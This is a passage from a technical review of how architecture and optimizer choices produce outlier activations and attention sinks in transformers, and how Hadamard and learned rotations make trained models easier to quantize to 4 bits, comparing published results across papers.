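Sun, Canziani and colleagues made the widest set of comparisons. They used AdamW to train Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters, changing one part of the setup at a time. They report a training budget of 100 billion tokens, but their listed settings of 5,000 steps with 2 million tokens each total only 10 billion. Their *sink ratio* is the share of attention heads in which some token in the first half of a 64-token text receives more than 30% of the attention on average.

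| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich normalization | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich normalization, query-key version | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Per-channel gate computed from the current vector | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |

Each row gives single values without error ranges, so perplexity differences of 0.1 mean little. The drops in the largest activation are much too big to dismiss for that reason. Only the gate removes the sinks as well.

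### Limits on what a block can write

In the baseline, RMSNorm rescales each block's input, but nothing limits the size of its output, so one feed-forward block can add thousands to a coordinate. *Sandwich normalization* adds a second RMSNorm at the block's output. If the gains are 1 and the model has 4,096 coordinates, the normalized output has a length of √4,096 = 64. No block can then add more than 64 to any coordinate, so a value of 520 would require contributions from at least nine blocks.

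Learned gains can raise this limit, which may be why Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 still develop massive activations even though they normalize each block's output.

The query-key version normalizes only the queries and keys instead of a block's whole input. This almost eliminated the spikes, so Sun, Canziani and colleagues concluded that spikes mainly serve to influence queries and keys. But in this version the value matrices and feed-forward blocks also read the stream without normalization, so a value in the thousands would severely disrupt them. Training may avoid spikes for that reason alone. The team cites the OLMo 3 models for this design. An earlier model in that family, OLMo-2-7B, was the only public model in the survey of 18 without massive activations, possibly because of a similar design.

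*DynamicTanh* replaces RMSNorm with tanh, which squeezes each coordinate separately to between −1 and 1. RMSNorm turns the vector (100, 1, −1, 1) into about (2.00, 0.02, −0.02, 0.02), whereas halving each coordinate and applying tanh gives about (1.00, 0.46, −0.46, 0.46). The large coordinate no longer shrinks the others, so a spike cannot make a token's vector nearly constant. The first token still became a sink in more heads than in the baseline, through some mechanism that does not require large values.

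Two of these designs favor the native axes more than an ordinary transformer does. DynamicTanh applies tanh to each coordinate separately, which does not commute with rotation, so we generally cannot rotate the model's residual stream and adjust its weights to get an equivalent model. The learned gains of sandwich normalization act on what a block adds to the stream, so we cannot fold them into the next matrix that reads the stream, and a rotated version of the model would need an extra matrix there. A model can therefore have much smaller outliers even though its architecture favors its axes more.

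He et al. trained models with 130 million parameters using LayerNorm, RMSNorm and a version of RMSNorm without learned gains, and all of them developed outliers. The version without gains had the highest kurtosis, so separate gains for each coordinate cannot be the only cause. Outliers also appeared when the models normalized the stream after each addition. He et al. then removed normalization from the blocks' inputs altogether.

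Their replacement, the *outlier-protected block*, needs other measures to keep training stable. It multiplies each block's output by a factor below 1, which is smaller in deeper networks. It also normalizes queries and keys, because without this or a similar control a head's attention can collapse onto single tokens. Optionally, it also rescales the input to the feed-forward block's nonlinear function. With 1.2 billion parameters, standard and outlier-protected models both reached a perplexity of 13.9. With 7 billion parameters and 6 billion training tokens, average kurtosis exceeded 600 in the standard model but stayed below 10 in the outlier-protected model, with about the same loss. The kurtosis figures use the team's own measure, which is 1 when all coordinates have the same root mean square.

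Smaller block outputs also keep the tokens' vectors from becoming too similar, which lowers the maximum kurtosis that token similarity allows. He et al. saw fewer outliers when they scaled down the block outputs of a standard model, which supports this explanation.

### Why a gate replaces the sink

A head with a gate does not need a sink, because the gate can reduce its output to almost nothing wherever its attention goes. This predicts that a gate will remove sinks only if it can nearly close, and can do so at some tokens and stay open at others. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested the second condition by varying what the gate depends on:

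| Gate | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| One per head, computed from the current vector | 6.4% | 186 |
| One for all heads, computed from the current vector | 31.2% | 316 |
| One per head, the same for every token | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| Computed from the token's position | 41.1% | 1,755 |
| Computed from the token's original embedding | 31.1% | 1,966 |

A gate that ignores the context leaves most of the attention sinks in place. A gate computed from the current token's vector can turn off a head when the preceding text makes that head irrelevant, because the vector reflects that text. Using one gate for all heads works less well, presumably because different heads are useful at different tokens.

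Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested both conditions in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, a paper from Alibaba's Qwen team. Their mixture-of-experts model has 15 billion parameters, of which 2.5 billion are active for each token, and they trained each version on 400 billion tokens with AdamW. The activation column gives the largest value in each layer, averaged over all layers.

| Gate | Average gate value | Activation | Attention to first token | Perplexity |
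|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1,053 | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| One per number in each head's output | 0.116 | 94 | 4.8% | 5.761 |
| One per head | 0.172 | 98 | 7.3% | 5.792 |
| Shared by all heads | 0.271 | 286 | 30.1% | 5.801 |
| On the value vectors | 0.221 | 125 | 29.7% | 5.820 |
| The same for every token | 0.335 | 471 | 36.4% | 5.917 |
| Limited to values between 0.5 and 1 | 0.653 | 892 | 45.1% | 5.900 |

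The gate in the last row depends on the current token, as the successful gates do, but it can never reduce an output by more than half. With this gate, the sinks and most of the activation size remained. This is strong evidence that a gate's ability to close matters, not just the extra parameters or the added nonlinearity.

The gate on value vectors removed most of the large activations but left 29.7% of attention on the first token. Such a gate can shrink the first token's value vector, but the head's attention weights must still add up to 1, so the head has to attend to some token. That token apparently doesn't need to have large activations.

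The gated models also tolerated higher learning rates. At a maximum rate of 0.008, a standard model with 1.7 billion parameters and 48 layers trained badly or diverged, while the gated version trained normally. Large activations cannot fully explain this difference, because clipping every block output at 300, or even at 100, did not solve the problem. Qiu and colleagues released gated models and reported that neither their dense model nor their mixture-of-experts model had an attention sink after 3.5 trillion training tokens.

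### Large spikes with few sinks

Spikes and sinks often do not grow and shrink together, which suggests that spikes do more than create sinks. In the 7-billion-parameter runs, removing weight decay raised the largest activation to 12,275 but lowered the sink ratio to 33.8% and worsened perplexity to 10.4.

Changing Adam's β₂, which sets how quickly older squared gradients lose weight in its running average, also changed both measures. The baseline value of 0.95 averages over roughly the last 20 steps. With β₂ at 0.9, the largest activation was 2,832 and the sink ratio was 49.0%, while perplexity did not change. Raising β₂ to 0.999, which averages over about 1,000 steps, lowered the largest activation to 1,855 and the sink ratio to 20.9% but raised perplexity to 10.7.

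A larger spike does not necessarily strengthen an attention sink, because RMSNorm scales spikes of 3,818 and 12,275 to almost the same size before they reach the attention block.

The most striking mismatch between sinks and spikes came from models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained to predict only tokens with a long context. When the loss counted only positions from 1,024 to 4,096, the sink ratio fell to 13.0% and the largest activation rose to 38,470, while perplexity stayed at 10.1. The team concluded that sinks mainly help with short-range prediction. But they measured the sink ratio on texts of 64 tokens, and the loss had never included such early positions, so the low ratio may partly reflect unfamiliar conditions. A greater need for sinks does not seem to explain the tenfold larger spike.

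Attention heads need enough dimensions to separate the sink's key from ordinary keys. When each of the 32 heads had 8 dimensions instead of 128, the sink ratio was 4.1% and the largest activation was 291, but perplexity rose to 11.3. Part of that rise came from the smaller total capacity of attention. Using 512 heads of 8 dimensions restored that capacity and lowered perplexity to 10.7, but the sink ratio rose to 11.0% and the largest activation to 1,205.

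The feed-forward design mainly affects how efficiently a model builds spikes. Spikes don't require the quadratic amplifier in Llama's feed-forward blocks, since the largest activation in a model with the older GELU design reached 3,369. Replacing each feed-forward block with a single linear layer lowered the largest activation to 688, and replacing them all with attention blocks lowered it to 637. These two models built up large values gradually over several layers, and both still had more sinks than the baseline.

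### A penalty on large values

Liang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *TWEO*, left the network unchanged and added a penalty to the training loss. The penalty divides every number in the stream after each block by 3, raises it to the fourth power and averages the results. A value of 1.5 contributes 0.06 before averaging, and a value of 30 contributes 10,000. The team compared this with three changes to attention in Swin-T, an image model with 28 million parameters:

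| Change | Accuracy | Largest value during training | Largest value after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2% | 1,556 | 534 |
| A learned extra key and value | 81.1% | 478 | 135 |
| Softmax-1 | 81.4% | 811 | 143 |
| Gated attention | 80.7% | 976 | 126 |
| TWEO penalty | 81.4% | 22 | 15 |

The learned key and value act as a built-in sink, so no real token has to serve as one. In a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model, adding them reduced the largest value from 823 to 163, while the penalty reduced it to 17. With the penalty, the largest value in a 7-billion-parameter GPT-2 model was only 20.

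TWEO's penalty depends strongly on the choice of axes. Randomly rotating a 768-dimensional vector with only one nonzero coordinate makes its penalty about 257 times smaller on average. For a vector of fixed length, the penalty is lowest when all coordinates have the same magnitude, which gives a kurtosis of 1. TWEO therefore discourages alignment with the axes more strongly than an optimizer that treats all axes alike. If TWEO pushed kurtosis well below 3, the native basis would again be privileged, with unusually light tails.

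Liang and colleagues also argue that outliers do not depend on the data. Random noise produced values above 1,000 in a trained Qwen2.5 model, while real text produced none above 10 in an untrained one. The trained weights can therefore produce outliers without meaningful input, as one would expect if almost any first token triggers a spike. But the training data may still have helped form those weights.

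### Largest values and alignment

The 7-billion-parameter runs measure the largest activation, which is not a measure of basis alignment. For example, a random rotation of Llama 2 7B would reduce its largest activation from 2,622 to about 180 without shortening any vector. DynamicTanh and the gates achieved values close to this. A low maximum could therefore mean either that the model has no large vector or that it has one spread over many coordinates.

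The largest activation also depends on the stream's overall scale. If a model's whole stream shrank tenfold, its largest activation would also fall tenfold, but its kurtosis would stay the same, and RMSNorm would cancel most of the difference. Distinguishing uniform shrinkage from a reduction in outliers requires both the length of each token's vector and its kurtosis across coordinates.

### Two factors together

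The architecture and optimizer results are easier to reconcile if the architecture explains why large activations form and the optimizer explains why they align with a few coordinates. With ordinary attention and normalization, a large, nearly constant vector at a few tokens is useful to the model. By the symmetry argument, that vector would work equally well in any direction. An optimizer that scales each weight's update separately may favor directions along a few coordinates. He et al. similarly suggest that extreme outliers come from an interaction between normalized block inputs and such optimizers.

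To test this, an experiment has to vary both factors. He and colleagues did so in OPT-style models with 125 million parameters, using AdamW and SOAP, which runs AdamW in rotated axes. The table adds their outlier-protected block to the standard and gated results from the optimizer comparison, with perplexity in brackets:

| Block | Kurtosis with AdamW | Kurtosis with SOAP |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61.4 (15.40) | 5.1 (14.80) |
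| Gated attention | 28.8 (14.99) | 16.7 (14.65) |
| Outlier-protected | 12.0 (14.96) | 1.2 (14.71) |

Randomly chosen axes would usually give a kurtosis between 1 and about 3, depending on how similar the tokens are. Only the outlier-protected model trained with SOAP falls in that range. Changing only the architecture or only the optimizer also reduces the outliers, as the two-factor account predicts. The exception is the gated model, which had a higher kurtosis than the standard model when trained with SOAP.

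Kaul and colleagues also varied both factors, comparing Adam with OrthoAdam, each with and without softmax-1. In their GPT-2 models, softmax-1 had almost no effect on the outliers at ordinary tokens, so the need for a sink cannot explain those outliers. Removing the outliers at the first token required both OrthoAdam and softmax-1.

If the optimizer alone chose the direction of the large vector, OrthoAdam with ordinary softmax should have spread that vector over all coordinates, but the first token's kurtosis stayed in the hundreds. Either OrthoAdam still favored the native axes to some extent, or ordinary attention also helps concentrate the vector on a few of them. Repeating the experiment with a fully rotation-equivariant optimizer and no per-coordinate gains would help decide between these explanations.

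## Rotating a trained model to make it easier to quantize

Changing the optimizer or the architecture helps only with models that haven't been trained yet. To run an existing model in low precision, engineers can use the rotation symmetry of the residual stream. They rotate the stream, adjust the weights to match, and quantize the rotated model. The rotation spreads the outliers over all the coordinates, so rounding destroys far less of the other information in the stream.

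### One scale for many numbers

Quantization stores each number as a small integer and multiplies it by a scale s that many numbers share. With b bits and levels placed evenly around zero, the usual choice is

s = max|xₖ| / (2ᵇ⁻¹ − 1),

and each value xₖ becomes s·round(xₖ/s). At 4 bits the levels run from −7 to 7, so s is one seventh of the largest magnitude. Ichikawa, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *OneComp*, calculate that the weights of a model with 70 billion parameters take up about 140 GB at 16 bits and 35 GB at 4 bits. The rounding error of each value can be as large as s/2, so one large number makes the rounding coarser for every number that shares its scale.

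For example, take a vector with one outlier:

x = (20, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, 1, −1)

The scale is 20/7, or about 2.86. Dividing 1 by 2.86 gives 0.35, which rounds to 0. The outlier is recovered exactly, but all seven small values become 0, for a total squared error of 7.

A separate scale for each coordinate would avoid this loss, but most hardware does not support it. Each output of a weight matrix is a sum of products Aᵢₖxₖ over all coordinates k. If the coordinates share one scale, the chip can add integers and multiply the total by the scale once, but with separate scales it would have to rescale every term before adding. Engineers therefore usually give each token its own scale, or use one for each group of about 128 coordinates.

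Earlier methods treated outlier coordinates separately. *LLM.int8()* keeps them in 16 bits. *SmoothQuant* divides them by constants and multiplies the matching weights by the same constants. *DFRot* (2024) argues that such scaling only moves the outliers from the activations into the weights.

### Hadamard rotations

A *Hadamard matrix*, scaled to be orthogonal, has entries that are all 1/√n or −1/√n. Sylvester's construction doubles its size at each step by arranging three copies of the matrix and one negated copy in a square and dividing by √2. Multiplying x by the 8 by 8 version gives

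y = (7.42, 7.42, 6.01, 6.01, 8.84, 6.01, 7.42, 7.42).

The largest value is now 8.84, so the scale is only 1.26 and y rounds to the levels (6, 6, 5, 5, 7, 5, 6, 6). The squared error is about 0.37, which is 19 times smaller than before. Rotating back does not change the length of the error, and it gives

(20.54, 0.89, 0.89, 0.89, −0.89, −0.89, 0.89, −0.89).

Every small value keeps its sign and is off by only about 0.11.

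The effect is just as strong at the width of a real model. Suppose 4,095 coordinates have a standard deviation of 1 and one coordinate equals 100. Without rotation, the 4-bit scale is 14.3 and the ordinary coordinates all round to zero. After a Hadamard rotation, the outlier shifts each coordinate up or down by only 100/64, or about 1.6. The largest value is then around 5 and the scale around 0.7, so the average squared error is about 0.045, or 4.5% of the ordinary coordinates' variance.

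Any random rotation spreads an outlier, but a Hadamard matrix spreads a single outlier evenly. If a vector of 4,096 coordinates has only one nonzero value, a Hadamard rotation gives every coordinate the same magnitude. A uniformly random rotation gives roughly Gaussian coordinates, the largest of which is typically about 3.8 times that magnitude, so the quantization scale is also about 3.8 times as large. A Hadamard rotation also takes less computation, because a fast algorithm needs only about n·log₂n additions, or 49,152 for n = 4,096, compared with nearly 17 million multiplications for an arbitrary matrix. Engineers usually flip the signs of random columns first, which gives many different Hadamard rotations of the same size.

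In the example, all the rotated values lie between 6 and 9, so most of the 15 levels go unused. This is because the outlier is in the first coordinate, which the matrix multiplies by the same positive number in every rotated value. In any other position, the outlier would push half of the values toward 7 and half toward −7. *LightRot* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) moves the largest outlier in each group to the first position and spreads the levels only between the group's smallest and largest values. With 16 such levels, the error in the example would fall to about 0.04. For the 5% of groups in Llama 2 7B with the worst outliers, the method made the range 3.9 times narrower on average.

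### Merging rotations into a model

According to *DFRot*, Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024), in *QuaRot*, were the first to use the stream's rotation symmetry for quantization. They prepare a Llama-style model in these steps:

1. Convert LayerNorm to RMSNorm if necessary, and fold the normalization gains into the reading matrices.
2. Choose one rotation R for the whole residual stream and merge it into every matrix that touches the stream, as in the symmetry argument.
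3. Rotate the value vectors within each attention head, and merge this rotation into the value and output matrices.
4. Insert a Hadamard transform just before the down-projection of each feed-forward block, and merge its inverse into the down-projection.
5. Apply a Hadamard transform to the queries and keys of each head after the model has added position information to them.
6. Quantize the new weights in advance, and the activations while the model runs.

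Step 2 adds no computation when the model runs, because the new matrices have the same sizes as the old ones. Step 3 adds none either. A head with value matrix V, output matrix O and attention weights pₜ writes OΣₜpₜVxₜ to the stream. Because the attention weights are scalars, replacing V with HV and O with OHᵀ leaves this output unchanged.

The transforms in steps 4 and 5 have to run "online", meaning anew for every token. In a feed-forward block, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so the rotation has to come after it and cannot be absorbed into an earlier matrix. Queries and keys need an online transform because the position encoding rotates pairs of coordinates by angles that depend on the token's position, and this does not generally commute with a Hadamard transform. Applying the same Hadamard transform to both the query and the key leaves their dot product unchanged,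 and therefore the attention weights too. QuaRot also runs an online transform across the outputs of different heads. The part of this transform that mixes heads has to come after the attention step, because each head has its own attention weights.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SpinQuant*, use a similar set of rotations, which they number R₁ to R₄:

| Rotation | What it rotates | When it runs | Why the output stays the same |
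|---|---|---|---|
| R₁ | the residual stream | merged in advance | the stream's rotation symmetry |
| R₂ | the value vectors of each head | merged in advance | attention only adds up multiples of the value vectors |
| R₃ | queries and keys | online | rotating both preserves their products |
| R₄ | the neurons before the down-projection | online | the down-projection contains the inverse |

Only R₁ relies on the symmetry of the residual stream. R₄ is not evidence that the neuron axes are arbitrary, because the rotation comes after the nonlinear function has acted on the neurons along their original axes.

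The online transforms add little time on ordinary hardware. On a laptop processor, Liu and colleagues measured 177.2 milliseconds per token for Llama 3 8B at 16 bits. With 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, the model took 58.9 milliseconds using only merged rotations and 63.9 with the online ones as well. The relative overhead is larger on a chip built for 4-bit arithmetic, because the transforms run before quantization and need floating-point numbers. Kim and colleagues estimate that the transforms add over 35% to the energy use of Llama 2 7B's layers on such a chip. They reduce this overhead by rotating groups of 128 coordinates separately.

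Merging the rotation into the weights also works for mixture-of-experts models. *CodeQuant* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses one rotation for all of the experts and the router that chooses among them. The router is a single matrix that reads the stream, so it absorbs the inverse rotation just as the experts' reading matrices do. *CodeQuant* applies this to four models, including Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral-8x7B.

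### Rotating the weights alone

Rotation for quantization was first applied to weights. *QuIP* (Chee, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) calls a weight matrix *μ-incoherent* if no entry is larger in magnitude than μ times the root mean square of all its entries. The smaller μ is, the more evenly the matrix uses the available levels. For the eight numbers in the example, the ratio of the largest magnitude to the root mean square is 2.8 before rotation and 1.24 afterwards.

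Making the weights similar in size is not enough, because some rounding errors matter more than others. If W is the weight matrix, Ŵ is its rounded version and x is an input, the goal is to minimize the average of |(Ŵ − W)x|². When one coordinate of x is always large, errors in the matching column of W account for most of this average. Chee and colleagues therefore also want the directions in which errors matter most to be "unaligned with the coordinate axes". They prove that in the worst case, when these directions lie exactly along the axes, their adaptive rounding method is no better than ordinary rounding.

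QuIP multiplies each weight matrix W by random orthogonal matrices U and V to get UWVᵀ, quantizes the result, and undoes both rotations when the model runs. Because it treats each weight matrix separately, it needs no symmetry of the network as a whole. To limit the extra computation, Chee and colleagues build each large rotation from two small ones. Rotating a vector with 4,096 coordinates then takes about 524,000 multiplications with two 64 by 64 matrices, instead of nearly 17 million with one full matrix.

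Chee and colleagues reported the first usable language models with 2 bits per weight. In models with more than 2 billion parameters, the performance gap between 2-bit and 4-bit versions was small, and it shrank as the models grew. Rotating the weights also improved several existing rounding methods. QuIP#, the successor to their method, replaced the random orthogonal matrices with randomized Hadamard matrices. Liu and colleagues quote a WikiText-2 perplexity of 5.6 for Llama 2 7B with 4-bit QuIP# weights, compared with 5.5 at 16 bits.

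A later experiment separates the effect of rotation from that of the rounding method. Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues quantized only the weights of Llama 2 70B with GPTQ, a rounding method that adjusts the remaining weights after each column to compensate for earlier errors. The perplexity at 16 bits is 3.32:

| Bits per weight | GPTQ | GPTQ after rotation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.87 | 3.41 |
| 3 | 5.91 | 3.72 |
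| 2 | 25.30 | 5.60 |

### Rotating in order to delete coordinates

*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues) uses the same symmetry to make some coordinates small enough to delete, whereas quantization works best when all coordinates are about equally large.

The method runs sample texts through a model and collects the normalized vectors that each block reads. It then computes their *principal components*, the perpendicular directions along which the vectors are largest, ranked by size. It rotates the stream so that these directions become its coordinates, then deletes the lowest-ranked coordinates along with the matching rows and columns of the weights. Before the deletion, the rotated model still computes its original function.

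The principal components differ between blocks, so every block gets its own rotation. The residual stream must then change basis from one block to the next. If the two blocks use rotations Q₁ and Q₂, the residual connection needs an additional multiplication by Q₂Q₁ᵀ during inference.

The SliceGPT paper compares its method with SparseGPT, which sets two of every four weights to zero. With a quarter of the coordinates deleted and no further training, Llama 2 70B had a WikiText-2 perplexity of 4.60, compared with 4.98 for SparseGPT and 3.32 for the full model. For Llama 2 7B, the values were 7.24, 8.69 and 5.47. The comparison favors SliceGPT somewhat, because its models keep more parameters. On five multiple-choice tests, the sliced 70B model retained 96% of the full model's accuracy, or 99% after some fine-tuning.

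Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues first planned to compare their method with deleting the columns or rows with the smallest norm, without a rotation, but perplexity rose into the thousands after they removed just a few. Evidently, the information a model can do without does not align with individual native coordinates, even small ones.

### Four-bit models in 2024

QuaRot made it possible to store the weights, the activations and the *cache*, which holds the keys and values of earlier tokens, in 4 bits without exempting any coordinates. The table gives WikiText-2 perplexities from the QuaRot paper, which are now mainly of historical interest:

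| Method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 5.47 | 4.88 | 3.32 |
| SmoothQuant | 83.12 | 35.88 | – |
| OmniQuant | 14.26 | 12.30 | – |
| QUIK, with 256 coordinates in higher precision | 8.87 | 7.78 | 6.91 |
| QuaRot, random orthogonal matrix for the stream | 7.45 | 5.84 | 4.07 |
| QuaRot, Hadamard matrix for the stream | 6.10 | 5.40 | 3.79 |

The models in the two QuaRot rows compute the same function at full precision, so the difference between their results comes only from rounding. On six multiple-choice and word-prediction tests, the 4-bit version of the 70B model averaged 76.0%, compared with 77.1% at 16 bits. Llama 3 lost more, with perplexity rising from 6.14 to 8.16 for the 8B model and from 2.86 to 6.66 for the 70B model.

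Liu and colleagues tested how much the choice of rotation matters. They applied a different random rotation to each of 100 copies of Llama 2 7B, quantized each copy's weights and activations to 4 bits, and averaged its accuracy over eight reasoning tests. The best copy scored 13 points higher than the worst. With random Hadamard rotations, scores varied less but still differed by up to 6 points.

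They therefore learn R₁ and R₂ instead of drawing them at random. The weights stay fixed while an optimization program adjusts the two rotations to reduce the prediction loss of the model with quantized activations. An ordinary gradient step would leave the set of orthogonal matrices, so each step multiplies the current rotation by

(I − ½αY)⁻¹(I + ½αY),

where α is the step size. The matrix Y comes from the gradient and satisfies Yᵀ = −Y, which makes the whole factor orthogonal. The procedure takes 100 steps on 800 text samples, or about 25 minutes for Llama 2 7B.

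The table shows average accuracy with weights, activations and cache all at 4 bits:

| Version | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 66.9% | 69.6% |
| GPTQ without rotation | 36.8% | 40.5% |
| Learned R₁ and R₂ only | 56.0% | 52.6% |
| Learned R₁ and R₂, online R₃ and R₄ | 64.0% | 65.5% |

The online rotations add 8 to 13 points, so outliers in the residual stream are only part of the problem at 4 bits. With 8-bit activations and cache, the merged rotations alone were enough, and Llama 2 7B scored 65.8% with or without the online rotations.

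SpinQuant's best-known comparison is less reliable. Liu and colleagues report that learned rotations beat random Hadamard rotations by up to 16.2 points, with the largest gain on Mistral 7B. But the paper lists the same two Mistral scores for the full set of random rotations as for learned R₁ and R₂ without the online transforms, so one pair is probably a copying error. In all the other comparisons, learning the rotation gained between 0.9 and 3.3 points.

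Liu and colleagues measured a perplexity of about 20 for QuaRot on Llama 3 70B with 4-bit weights, activations and cache, while Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues had originally reported 6.66. Liu and colleagues attribute QuaRot's poor score to variation between random rotations. Either that variation or differences in how the two teams set up the quantization could explain the disagreement.

### Results in 2026

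*ConQuR* (2026) rotates activations to make their coordinates as equal in magnitude as possible, which keeps the largest one small. Thrash, Abbasi and Kolouri scale each activation vector to length 1, rotate it, and find the nearest vector whose coordinates are all 1/√d or −1/√d. They then compute the single rotation that brings all the vectors as close as possible to these targets, and repeat with new texts. If C is the sum of the outer products of targets and activations, with singular value decomposition C = UΣVᵀ, the best rotation is UVᵀ, so they don't need gradient steps.

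They tested five methods with weights, activations and cache at 4 bits. DartQuant, like ConQuR, fits its rotations to the distribution of the activations instead of training them on the model's prediction loss. The table gives average accuracy on nine tests, which are not the same as those in the earlier papers:

| Method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 61.2% | 66.0% | 72.7% |
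| QuaRot | 57.5% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| DFRot | 57.8% | 60.9% | 59.6% |
| SpinQuant | 57.6% | 61.0% | 65.5% |
| DartQuant | 58.0% | 61.2% | 67.6% |
| ConQuR | 57.9% | 61.7% | 68.1% |

On the two smaller models, QuaRot's fixed Hadamard rotations come within a point of the best method. On Llama 3 70B they are more than 10 points behind, so how evenly a rotation spreads the activations can matter a lot in some models. The best methods still lose 3 to 5 points compared with 16-bit precision. These results are for integer quantization with one scale per token. Rotation can help less or even do harm in formats that give each small block of numbers its own scale.

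Like the TWEO penalty, ConQuR favors a kurtosis of 1, so the best basis for quantization would itself be privileged. Liu and colleagues found that an ordinary random rotation in Llama 2 7B reduced the kurtosis only to about 3 in all layers, from over 200 in many of them.

### Function and rounding error

By the symmetry argument, a trained transformer computes the same function in any rotated basis if the arithmetic is exact. Elhage and colleagues had already found that this very nearly holds in real arithmetic at moderate precision. In QuaRot, Llama 2 70B had a perplexity of 3.33 after rotation and simple rounding of its weights, activations and cache to 8 bits, compared with 3.32 for the original at 16 bits.

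The choice of axes matters a great deal at 4 bits. Llama 2 7B is almost useless when rounded along its native axes, and SpinQuant's 13-point spread in scores is between rotated copies that would all give identical answers at full precision. A low score for one of these copies shows only that its coordinates suit the quantizer badly, not that the model relied on the axes the rotation replaced.

The success of rotation is also no evidence about why training put the outliers on single coordinates. A Hadamard matrix spreads a large coordinate equally well whether Adam, the attention mechanism or something else produced it. An engineer could even take a model without outlier coordinates, such as the one Park and colleagues trained, and rotate it so that one axis points along the average vector of the attention sink. If that vector is long and nearly constant, the rotated model would have a massive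 activation that training didn't put there, and a second rotation would remove it.

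## Where rotation stops helping quantization

Rotation helps quantization most when all the coordinates share one scale and the rotation can be merged into the weights without adding computation at inference. When either condition fails, rotation may help little or even reduce accuracy, and methods that work along the model's native axes become competitive again.

### Outliers behind a nonlinear function

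In Llama 2 7B, massive activations begin as extreme neuron values inside the second layer's feed-forward block. In *SignRot*, Gim, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured a value of 1,510 in one of the block's 11,008 neurons. A rotation of these neurons has to run during inference, and a learned one would take about 121 million multiplications per token, 2.7 times as many as the down-projection after it. Engineers therefore use a Hadamard transform, which is fast but not fitted to the model.

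A random Hadamard transform adds 1,510/√11,008, or about 14.4, to half of the rotated values and subtracts it from the other half. The remaining neurons contribute so little that every rotated value has a magnitude between 13.1 and 15.6. Sixteen evenly spaced levels from −15.6 to 15.6 are 2.1 apart, and most of them fall between −13.1 and 13.1, where there are no values.

SignRot closes this gap by flipping the sign of each rotated value in which the outlier was multiplied by a negative entry of the Hadamard matrix. All the values then lie between 13.1 and 15.6, so 16 levels covering them are only 0.17 apart. The flips leave the largest magnitude unchanged, so they help only if the levels aren't centered on zero. LightRot has a similar effect because it moves the outlier to the position where all the matrix entries are positive.

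The same flips work for every text because the extreme neuron stays the same. Gim and colleagues found that in the first layer with such outliers, all affected tokens shared the same largest neuron in each of six dense models, and within each expert of a mixture-of-experts model. In some of the last layers, the largest neuron varied from token to token.

Adding SignRot to QuaRot lowered the perplexity of a 4-bit Llama 3 70B from 6.60 to 5.88. Part of this drop came from using uncentered quantization levels, because the original QuaRot centers its levels on zero. When both versions used uncentered levels, SignRot's sign flips lowered perplexity from 6.16 to 5.88. The flips made little difference in the smaller models. Averaged over ten runs, they lowered perplexity from 7.94 to 7.88 in Llama 3 8B and from 6.06 to 6.05 in Llama 2 7B.

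By Gim and colleagues' approximation, the rotated values split into two groups when one neuron accounts for more than half of the vector's squared length, so the neuron's size alone does not determine whether they split. In the last layer of Llama 3 8B, about three tokens per 2,048 meet the 2024 definition of massive activations, but only 5.1% of those tokens split. In layer 30 of Mistral 7B, no token meets that definition, yet in nearly three tokens per text, one neuron accounts for more than half of the squared length.

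### A separate scale for each block

Newer chips support 4-bit formats that give every small block of numbers its own scale. Egiazarian, Panferov and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization*, compared the two main ones, MXFP4 and NVFP4. Both store each number as 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a sign, but they scale these levels differently:

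| | MXFP4 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers per block | 32 | 16 |
| Scale of each block | a power of two | an 8-bit floating-point number |
| Average bits per number | 4.25 | 4.5 |

A block scale already limits the damage from an outlier to its own block. For example, take two blocks of four numbers:

x = (20, 3, 3, −3 | 1, −1, 1, 1)

For simplicity, we again use the evenly spaced levels from −7 to 7. With one scale for all eight numbers, the scale is 2.86 and the whole second block rounds to zero. With a scale for each block, the second block survives exactly. A Hadamard rotation gives

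y = (8.84, 8.84, 7.42, 4.60 | 7.42, 7.42, 8.84, 3.18).

Both blocks now have the same largest value, so separate scales no longer help:

| | Squared error before rotation | Squared error after rotation |
|---|---|---|
| One scale for all eight numbers | 4.06 | 0.64 |
| One scale per block | 0.06 | 0.64 |

The result depends on the outlier's neighbors. If they were 1 instead of 3, they would round to zero, and rotation would still reduce the error. In a real model, however, the outlier has few neighbors. If the earlier vector of 4,095 ordinary coordinates and one equal to 100 is split into blocks of 16, the outlier ruins only 15 other values, while rotation makes the steps coarser in all 256 blocks. Rotation therefore raises the total squared error from roughly 45 to 80, whereas with a single scale it reduced the error more than twentyfold.

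Egiazarian and colleagues prove a general version of this tradeoff. They model native values with a heavy-tailed Laplace distribution and rotated values with a Gaussian. A number rounds to zero if it is smaller than 1/24 of its block's largest value. As the block size G grows, the share of the squared length that survives shrinks in proportion to (log G)²G^(−1/24) for the Laplace distribution and √(log G)·G^(−1/576) for the Gaussian. Rotation therefore preserves more of the squared length when blocks are large enough. In their simulations, rotation increased the average error at small block sizes.

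The type of scale also matters. NVFP4 can store a block's largest value to within about 6%, because it fits the scale closely to that value. MXFP4's scale must be a power of two. If the largest value is 10, the scale is 2, and 10/2 = 5 lies halfway between the levels 4 and 6, so 10 becomes 8 or 12. MXFP4 can therefore benefit more from shrinking the largest values.

### Rotating whole vectors or single blocks

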